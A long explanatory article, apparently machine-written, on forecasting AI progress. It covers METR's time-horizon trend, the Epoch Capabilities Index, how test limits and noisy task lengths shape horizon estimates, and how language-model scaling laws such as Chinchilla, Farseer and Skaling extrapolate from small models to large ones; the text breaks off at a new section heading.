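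Other critics argue that the measured trend is the wrong thing to extend. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with figures from inside AI companies. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. This is strong evidence against using METR's trend to forecast everyday work, but it does not show that the trend is wrong for METR's own tasks. Newsroom America similarly reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, even as time horizons on checkable tasks kept growing.

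Growth must eventually slow, but a fitted logistic curve is a poor way to predict when. One sceptic has bet Kokotajlo $250 that task lengths will grow more slowly than an exponential, and gives specific reasons that don't rely on a curve fit. Forecasts based on causes can also be wrong. A LessWrong analysis from early 2026 attributed the fast doubling to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies had been increasing the computing power for this training very quickly from a low base, and the author expected growth to return towards seven-month doublings during 2026 and 2027, once the training took up a large share of their budgets. Through November 2026, METR had reported no such slowdown.

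## How a test's scale and limits shape the trend

AI progress since late 2024 looks linear on one widely used measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and exponential on another, METR's time horizon. The index is a single number for each AI model that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from results on about 50 benchmarks. The highest index score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The table compares the two measures for five models, using the horizons that Lee gives.

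| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 153.3 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 155.0 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the index rose by 29 points and the horizon grew 180-fold.

### One set of results on two axes

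In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (August 2026), Naam, a critic of both measures, argues that they show nearly the same trend on differently stretched axes. Naam reports a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five index points go with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A rise of fourteen points a year is then 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's recent doubling time of four months. Replacing each index value C with 2^(C/5) turns the straight line into that exponential without any change in the models.

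The horizon closely tracks the number of tasks a model solves. METR's tasks run from about one second to 30 hours, or 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would bring another 6% of them within reach. The critic found almost exactly this relationship in METR's results. So if successive models solve a steadily growing share of the tasks, their horizons will grow exponentially.

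The match between the index and the horizon is not exact. A doubling of the horizon corresponded to 5.0 index points between GPT-4 and o1, 3.4 between o1 and GPT-5, and 2.5 between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of this decline may be noise, because the last horizon estimate is the least certain.

Taking either hours or doublings literally as a measure of progress leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.9 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one of 12 hours. Measured in hours, that one update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, yet it was 1.3 of the roughly 14 doublings since GPT-2. Still, hours have meaning outside AI research. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a doubled horizon might be worth twice as much to them.

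Changing the scale can affect a forecast because it changes which curve looks simplest, and forecasters tend to extend the simplest one. The change does not alter a forecast by itself, since any target on one scale has an equivalent on the other. A straight line extended through the index and an exponential extended through the horizons will agree only while each doubling of the horizon corresponds to the same number of index points.

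### How the index gets its steps

The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or steepness. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores, then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 to fix the scale. The zero and the size of a point are therefore arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

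The logistic curve determines which score gains count as equal gains in capability. The table shows how much capability three score improvements represent on a benchmark with a = 1. For comparison, the last column uses the Cauchy curve, which is also S-shaped but approaches its two ends more slowly.

| Score rises from | Logistic curve | Cauchy curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
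| 88% to 95% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

A model series that made these three improvements in three successive years would show steady progress under the logistic curve and rapid acceleration under the Cauchy curve.

Using many benchmarks helps to estimate a model's capability, C, because its scores on easy and hard benchmarks must all fit the same value. But this works only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, an analyst can apply any increasing function to all the C values and redraw each benchmark's curve so that every predicted score stays the same. The scores then determine only the order of the models.

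The critic also questions the index's acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training gain 6 points a year, less than half the rate for reasoning models. But many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onward test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models, and they have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. The new tests could therefore explain part of the steeper slope. Because they arrived at the same time as reasoning models, the two explanations can't be separated using the scores alone.

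METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up 1.9-fold depends on the same kind of scale, Anthropic's own version of the index. If an index point gained in 2026 stood for about half as much real improvement as one gained in 2024, the acceleration would disappear. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real gains, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also said the index could understate the acceleration if AI automates more of the research.

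### What the order of the models can support

Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a new record, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. Numbered from 1 to 13, their positions in the list have a 0.99 correlation with the index, so a chart of these numbers against release dates would look much like the chart of the index. But if companies had released twice as many intermediate versions, the numbers would have climbed twice as fast with no difference in AI progress. The order of the models therefore can't show how fast AI is improving or whether it is speeding up.

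Changing the scale doesn't change the time gaps between models. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was the first Chinese model to score above GPT-5, and it came out eight months later. Any increasing transformation of the index keeps the models in the same order, so the gap is still eight months. The order is uncertain, though, because GLM-5.1's 90% interval runs from 149.3 to 152.0, which includes GPT-5's score of 150.

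Results on mathematical programming puzzles also suggest that the choice of curve affects models' estimated horizons more than their ranking. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially as the time humans need grows. The two curves agree closely on the models' ranking, but their horizon estimates agree only to within an order of magnitude.

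### Equal multiples of time are not equal gains

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, which they allowed to flatten or steepen but not fall.

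The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 25 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4's 4-minute horizon to o1's 40-minute one falls in the flat stretch.

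To check that the extra flexibility was not just overfitting, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted their curves to four and predicted the fifth, doing this for each group in turn. Both of their versions beat the straight-line method on all 12 scores they used, with most of the improvement coming from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

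Nguyen and Fithian also scored each model's ability without converting difficulty back into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons on the logarithmic scale with an R² of 0.996, more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's trend line may therefore be a good measure of general ability on its tasks, even though the hours on the axis are less reliable.

The relationship between task length and difficulty matters most for extrapolation. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours, where the suite they analyzed ends. If difficulty had another flat stretch between 30 and 300 hours, time horizons would rise rapidly there even if ability grew at its usual pace. In a steep stretch, they would stall. A straight line fitted to the existing tasks cannot show whether either lies ahead.

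### What happens at the top of the test

On an ordinary benchmark, saturation looks like a plateau. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. Lee explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which makes a score much above 93% impossible without cheating. A logistic curve would fit these results well, but its ceiling would come from the flawed questions rather than from a limit on AI capability.

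On METR's test, saturation makes the horizon estimate very uncertain, especially upward. If a model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest well-covered tasks, its 50% horizon lies beyond them, and the estimate depends on the slope of the success curve. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and there are 20 eight-hour tasks, with nothing longer. A logistic curve through the two success rates gives these horizons:

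| Success on eight-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 45% (9 of 20) | 6 hours |
| 50% (10 of 20) | 8 hours |
| 55% (11 of 20) | 11 hours |
| 60% (12 of 20) | 19 hours |
| 65% (13 of 20) | 43 hours |

With two tasks fewer than 11, the estimate falls by about five hours, while with two more it rises by over 30. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, and its interval also extends much further above the estimate than below it, from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the figure to 8 or 20 hours, when it stood at 14.5.

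In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry recalculated models' time horizons without the tasks whose solutions are public. Most horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the suite's five public machine-learning research tasks, at which Opus 4.6 is especially good. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and Barry thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

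The human task times are another source of error. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human measurements for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Barry found that 80% of single human attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 4. Errors this large tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

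To estimate how much noise in the task lengths inflated the horizon, Barry added more noise, measured how the horizon changed and extended that relationship backward to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. The method itself extrapolates outside the tested range, and Barry could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10–15%.

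Human measurements of long tasks are rare because they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs.

On 8 May 2026, METR added its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about the precision of measurements above 16 hours. A horizon above 16 hours on that suite is good evidence that a model is strong, but it doesn't reliably show how much stronger the model is than the one before.

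The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also added more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, the models were weaker on tasks that need judgment than on coding. In one test, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update's longer tasks should narrow the intervals for today's models, but if the lengths of these tasks are as uncertain as those of the older ones, that error will still affect the horizons.

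### Why the 80% horizon depends on its definition

METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two parameters as the 50% horizon h:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The slope β has a large effect on the 80% horizon. With the 50% horizon h fixed at 12 hours, a slope of 0.5 gives an 80% horizon of 45 minutes, 0.6 gives 71 minutes and 0.8 gives just over 2 hours. METR's estimate of the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 70 minutes. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, lead author of the original paper, warned that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement.

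A strong model's 50% horizon depends partly on how it does on trivial tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take people a few minutes or less, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower everywhere. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better.

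The 80% horizon also depends on what "80% success" refers to. METR's curve gives the chance of success on a task drawn at random from those of a given length, some easy and some hard. Success could instead be measured on a task of typical difficulty for its length. Suppose a model always solves tasks below some difficulty limit and always fails those above it, and METR's curve gives it a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 71 minutes. Then 80% of 71-minute tasks are below its limit. But tasks of typical difficulty stay below the limit up to 12 hours, so the model's 80% horizon on those tasks is also 12 hours, about ten times METR's figure.

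Real models are less extreme, but Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. The LessWrong reanalysis, by Jonas Moss, found a gap of roughly this size, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) attributes it to such differences between tasks. METR's version suits a manager who knows only how long a job would take a person. A manager who can also recognize the harder jobs and keep them for people can give AI much longer ones.

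The suite cannot measure higher reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score 99% at any length, so every 99% horizon would be zero.

### Scores near zero

A test can also be too hard to show progress. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 8% of the time, and at 99%, 61% of the time. On a test with 20 such tasks, the first model would usually score zero, so the test couldn't distinguish it from a much worse one. Scores would later seem to jump suddenly even if the success rate per step had risen gradually.

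METR's own results include such jumps. Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at three of its public tasks. Less than three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of them and on 83% of attempts at another, but still failed every attempt at the third. The earlier zeros did not show which tasks the next model would be able to do. Likewise, every AI model would have scored zero on the Riemann hypothesis until the Claude-assisted proof that IBTimes Australia reported in November 2026, and those scores would have contained no trend to extend.

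Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works reasonably well for tasks AI can already do to some degree but badly for those it can't do at all. For example, a table of AI abilities in a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article did not mention programming, mathematics or image generation, which had become central by 2025. Erdil makes the same criticism of economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years, which assumed that the share of work language models could affect would stay fixed at about 20%.

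For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil suggests reasoning from the human brain. Current computers can match the brain's estimated computing power, so the missing piece is a good enough learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that the total computation needed to find one lies between what researchers have already used, perhaps 10^30 operations, and 10^45, a generous limit on what evolution could have used. If every power of ten is equally likely, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers 3 of the 15 powers, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this for uncertainty but argues that the true figure should be significantly higher.

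This avoids extrapolating from zero scores but depends on a choice of scale. If every amount of computation were equally likely, rather than every power of ten, the chance by 2030 would be almost zero. The argument gives a good reason not to treat a zero score as a permanent limit, but a much weaker basis for predicting dates. Some scores also stay at zero, as METR's third task shows.

### Benchmarks and real work

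Naam argues that the famous charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI completes tasks of various lengths in their own research. From these figures, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding task lengths inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

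How fast AI is improving at real work depends on the success level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two groups of tasks in March and October. The last two rows below come from drawing METR's logistic curve through those rates, with each group placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
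| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This calculation is rough because it uses only two groups, and its 80% figures lie well below the shortest tasks it includes. It suggests the 50% horizon in OpenAI's research doubled in about five months, not far from METR's four, while the 80% horizon would have needed about 19 months to double. Long tasks became much more feasible, but short ones did not become much more reliable. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

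METR agrees that its horizons do not describe ordinary jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score them. Its human times reflect how long a newcomer to the project would take, and Naam cites estimates that an expert could be up to ten times faster. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. Kwa says horizons vary enormously between fields and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. Kwa also notes that AI companies can train on any task a program can grade, so such benchmarks tend to overstate the models' ability.

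The important disagreement is whether the gap is stable. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months at a four-month doubling time, or by three years at seven months. If the gap is widening, the benchmark trend also overstates how fast AI is improving at real work. OpenAI's figures point to a fairly stable gap at 50% success and a widening one at 80%, but seven months of data from one company is too little to settle the question. The 33-fold figure is also uncertain because its benchmark horizon was converted from index points, not measured. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart in Naam's article is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although OpenAI's October figures come from newer models.

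In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further than Naam and argues that METR's benchmark gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. Witkin cites METR's own list of differences from real work, including automatic scoring, few limits on resources and no need to deal with other people. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of an employee's work. But OpenAI's success rate on 2–4 hour research tasks taken from its researchers' actual work doubled in seven months.

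## Predicting large models from small ones

A trend over release dates combines everything that AI companies change between models, while scaling laws isolate the effect of model size and amount of training. Researchers fit scaling laws to many small models and extend them to models too expensive to train more than once. The gap in computation between the two can be very large. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictable Scale* that a leading model often takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The largest run on the grid they released took about 4 × 10^21, roughly 2,400 times less.

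The formula usually predicts loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigns probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The model's loss is the average over a large sample of text. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0.

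### The floor under the loss

No model can reach zero, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. A scaling law can allow for this with a constant:

L = E + A × x^(−α)

Here x is the scale of training and E is the floor on the loss. A sets how far above the floor the loss starts, and α sets how fast it falls. Without E, the formula is a pure power law, which shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the true loss is 1 + 2x^(−0.3) and an analyst measures it for x from 1 to 100. The power law 3x^(−0.15) stays within about 6% of every measurement, but it approaches 0 as x grows, while the true loss approaches 1.

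| x | True loss, floor of 1 | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| 1 million | 1.03 | 0.38 |

The power law drops below the floor at about x = 1,500, and at x = 1,000,000 its prediction is little more than a third of the true loss. Measurements accurate to 1% would expose the mismatch in this example, because the power law is too high in the middle of the range and correct at both ends. A lower floor would leave a smaller bend, which could go unnoticed over a much wider range.

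### Two rules for spending compute

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted pure power laws to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The laws held over up to eight powers of ten in compute. With the best use of compute, the loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of compute, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes a millionfold increase. They saw no deviation from the power laws at the upper end, though they wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually".

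Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a larger compute budget must choose how to divide it between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27, which implies that most of any extra compute should go into model size.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different rule. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula with a floor:

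L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

For a fixed compute budget C, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in model size N would help as much as a 1% increase in training data D. This happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α + β)). Hoffmann and colleagues fitted exponents of about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which gives roughly C^0.45. Two other methods, which found the best model size at each budget directly from the training runs, gave C^0.50 and C^0.49. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

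The gap between the two scaling rules widens as compute increases. For a thousandfold increase, Kaplan's exponents give a model 155 times as large and 6.5 times as much data, while equal scaling makes both 32 times as large.

Developers had mostly followed the earlier advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the compute used to train Gopher would produce a better model if it were used on one a quarter of the size with four times the text. The model they trained to test this, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 per parameter. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and needed much less compute to run.

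That extrapolation succeeded even though Gopher's compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest in the experiments that compared model sizes at fixed compute. But a single large run could only show that Chinchilla's split was better than Gopher's, not that it was the best possible. The fitted formula had recommended a different size, 40 billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes in its 2026 account that some developers now depart from the Chinchilla rule, training small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to use.

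### Why the two rules differed

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a model makes at each training step. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan's team planned every run for the same length and used losses from partway through, which are higher than a run planned for the shorter length would reach. Short runs therefore looked worse than they were, especially at small budgets. This made the best model size seem too small at those budgets, and so made it seem to grow too fast as budgets rose. Many of Kaplan's models also had under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann's larger ones revealed a slight curvature.

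Others later blamed details of the fitting, as Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues recount in *Skaling* (2026). In 2024 Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song pointed to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. By their own formulas, the table holds half the parameters of a model with 8 layers and a width of 512, but only 5% of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Leaving it out understates the size of small models much more than large ones, so model size appears to grow faster with compute. The same year, Tomer Porian and colleagues added other causes, including settings that nobody had tuned separately for each model size.

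*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these explanations on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable scaling law, and tuning mattered far more. With 4 random combinations of settings per size, no law was visible, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss, against 28.1% at 134 million. Trying too few combinations therefore raises the loss of small models most, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is.

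None of these explanations depends on Kaplan's missing floor. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed Hoffmann's data. It disputed the reported confidence intervals but upheld the figure of about 20 tokens per parameter.

Researchers still disagree about how the best number of tokens per parameter changes at larger scales. Li and colleagues, whose scaling law is called Farseer, found that it rises steadily with compute. Videau and colleagues analyzed the same data and found that it falls by about 28% for each tenfold increase in compute, although it rose in their own, separate set of models. At ten times the compute of the Farseer data, their formula and Hoffmann's give optimal ratios that differ by a factor of about ten.

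### Trends that reversed

Task scores can change direction as models grow. In 2022 Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, and accepted eleven. One task was to end a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models had memorized the saying better and were more likely to give the usual ending.

An analyst who extended those trends would have predicted still worse results from bigger models. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tested models with up to 540 billion parameters and five times the training compute of those in the contest. Only four of the eleven tasks still got worse with size. On six, scores fell and then rose again (U-shaped scaling), and on one they only improved. Wei's team suggested that the U-shaped tasks contain an easier, misleading task. By their explanation, small models can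 do neither task, medium ones do the misleading one, and the largest can do what the question asks. Since four of the trends had not reversed, these results do not show that every such trend will.

Loss can also rise with size when a model sees the same data many times. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) trained networks with 13,000 to 74 million parameters to recognize handwritten digits. With all 60,000 training images, the best size was about 250,000 parameters, and larger networks overfitted. Hoffmann's formula can't describe this rise, because its predicted loss always falls as N grows.

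### Why loss is easier to predict than abilities

Loss changes smoothly because training reduces it directly, it averages over millions of tokens, and it gives partial credit for each token according to its probability. A task score may rest on a few hundred questions marked right or wrong, and it also depends on later stages of training. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) predicted both kinds of result for the same groups of models. On larger held-out runs, their typical error was 0.4% to 0.8% for loss and 1.1% to 2.2% for LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage.

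In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small models and present in large ones. Scores on tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then jumped. If abilities really developed this way, no curve fitted to small models could predict them.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the scoring method produced many of the sudden jumps in ability seen in larger models. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so it hides gradual progress, just as a long task does when every step must succeed. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

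Later research partly supports both sides. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that some abilities stay at the level of guessing until the loss falls below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. Lourie and colleagues cite 2026 work that also found irregularities that remain under better metrics, and Lourie's own 2025 analysis found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. But Lourie and colleagues also report a 2025 result by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and others that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if their losses are equal, even when their designs differ. In Lourie and colleagues' own experiments, two designs followed the same trend of accuracy against loss. Changing the training data breaks this link, but when the data is the same, a developer can use loss to choose between designs without being able to predict what the chosen model will be able to do.

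Caballero and colleagues studied how far ahead a jump can be predicted. Their formula joins several power laws with smooth bends and adds terms for the floor, the score of a random guesser and overfitting. They applied it to a puzzle in which a small network sees 40 bits and must work out whether an odd or even number of 4 particular bits are on, without being told which 4. The network shows no visible progress for its first few hundred training steps, yet the formula predicted the later improvement. Each data point averaged more than 100 training runs, an advantage that evaluators of large models lack. Even in a noise-free simulation of the task, the formula could predict what lay beyond a bend only if some of the fitted points were close enough to the bend.

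### Rival formulas on larger runs

Since 2025, developers of scaling laws have routinely left their most expensive training runs out of the fit and used them to test each formula's predictions. Li and colleagues fitted Farseer, a nine-parameter formula that lets the benefit of extra data depend on model size, to a grid drawn from about 1,000 trained models. On runs outside the grid, Farseer's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for Hoffmann's formula. For a model with 25.1 billion parameters, about four times the largest in the grid, Farseer's prediction of the loss was off by 0.47%.

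Errors also shrank as the fitted models got closer in size to the model being predicted. When Li and colleagues fitted only models with up to 1.9 billion parameters, their prediction of the loss at 6.4 billion was off by 0.6%. Including models with up to 5.4 billion parameters reduced the error to 0.06%.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small error in predicted loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. By Kaplan's exponent, a 2.5% error corresponds to about 1.6 times the compute, and a 0.5% error to about 10% more.

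Videau and colleagues proposed another formula, called Skaling:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula, in which extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size. The fitted k is about 0.4 on the Farseer data and 0.3 on a set of models the team trained itself ("Own data" in the table), so a larger model gains more from extra data. The table gives the team's average errors for three formulas.

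| Runs predicted | Hoffmann | Farseer | Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer data, inside the fitted range | 0.77% | 1.73% | 0.41% |
| Farseer data, three largest model sizes | 1.48% | 2.37% | 0.47% |
| Farseer data, 7 runs beyond the range in both size and data | 2.46% | 2.43% | 2.31% |
| Own data, inside the fitted range | 0.81% | 1.66% | 0.33% |
| Own data, 3 runs at about 10 times the largest grid run | 5.17% | 3.98% | 0.70% |

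Hoffmann's formula had an R² of 0.995 inside the Farseer range and 0.992 inside the other, so its errors outside those ranges were hard to predict from the scores. Its errors were also systematic, with opposite signs in different corners of the grid. In a separate test on the 112 most expensive Farseer runs, the average error was 0.60% for Skaling, 0.80% for Farseer and 2.34% for Hoffmann.

On the seven farthest runs, though, the three formulas were nearly tied, and Farseer's error was almost five times the average Li and colleagues had reported on their own test runs. Part of the reason may be that Videau's team fitted only 302 of the 404 grid runs, leaving out the largest models and data budgets, so the seven runs lay further beyond their range. They also found Farseer's formula hard to fit. Bryant and Liu fitted the whole grid, so the seven runs needed 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of their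 largest fitted run. In their test, Farseer's formula did substantially better than Hoffmann's and about as well as their own.

Bryant and Liu's formula adds a term for overfitting and an upper limit on the loss. They compared it with five other formulas in 18 tests on held-out runs, and it had the lowest error in 16. On Hoffmann's data, its error on the runs that used the most compute was 0.8%, against 2.3% for Hoffmann's own formula. One of the two exceptions involved small models trained on simple children's stories. Bryant and Liu's formula fitted the full data from these models better than a formula by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, with an error of 7.6% against 8.5%. But when both formulas had to predict the tenth of the runs that used the most compute, Bryant and Liu's had an error of 18.3%, against 7.9% for Muennighoff's.

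In October 2026, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* introduced another formula, tested it on runs with twice the compute of the largest fitted ones, and reported that it predicted better than Bryant and Liu's. Each of these papers found that its own new formula predicted best, but its authors chose the data and knew best how to fit that formula. The papers consistently find that formulas linking size and data predict better than Hoffmann's simple sum, at least up to about ten times the compute of the largest fitted runs. No public test comes near the 2,400-fold gap between the Farseer grid and a leading model.

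### The floor remains uncertain

Longer extrapolations depend more on E, the hardest parameter to measure. On the Farseer data, Hoffmann's formula puts the floor at 0.45 bits per character, Bryant and Liu's at about 0.10 and Skaling at 0.03. Videau and colleagues do not take their low figure literally. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data can't distinguish a constant floor from a term that is still shrinking slowly.

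*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses artificial data to show how distance affects forecasts. Even when the floor is known, a forecast's uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the distance from the fitted runs, and estimating the floor adds more. Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in real models. Their laws, fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters, made good predictions for models eight times larger, but the estimated floors varied widely when they repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 runs.

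Which design looks better can depend on how the floor is fitted. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Placing it before each layer's main computation worked better at the larger sizes they tested. The fitted curves predict that the other design overtakes it beyond those sizes if each design has its own floor, but never if they share one. They chose the first design, partly because it was easier to tune and partly because they trust the curves most near the data.

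Extrapolation has also worked for reinforcement learning. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models on mathematics problems and measured the share they got wrong. They fitted a power law to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict how fast a 72-billion-parameter model would improve. The prediction matched closely, though that model was only a little more than twice the size of the largest one used in the fit. Larger models learned faster, but the advantage began to level off beyond 32 billion parameters.

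Tan's formula predicts that the error rate falls towards zero with enough training. A few faulty test questions would keep the actual rate above zero, as happened on MMLU. The same training improved scores on other mathematics tests, but it barely changed them on programming and science and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

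## From a few attempts to unlimited effort

Evaluators who ask what a model could do want to know the success rate it would approach with unlimited attempts, tokens or money, but they have to estimate it from tests run on a small budget. The data determine this limit less well than any other part of the curve, just as with the floor in a training scaling law.

### Success after k attempts

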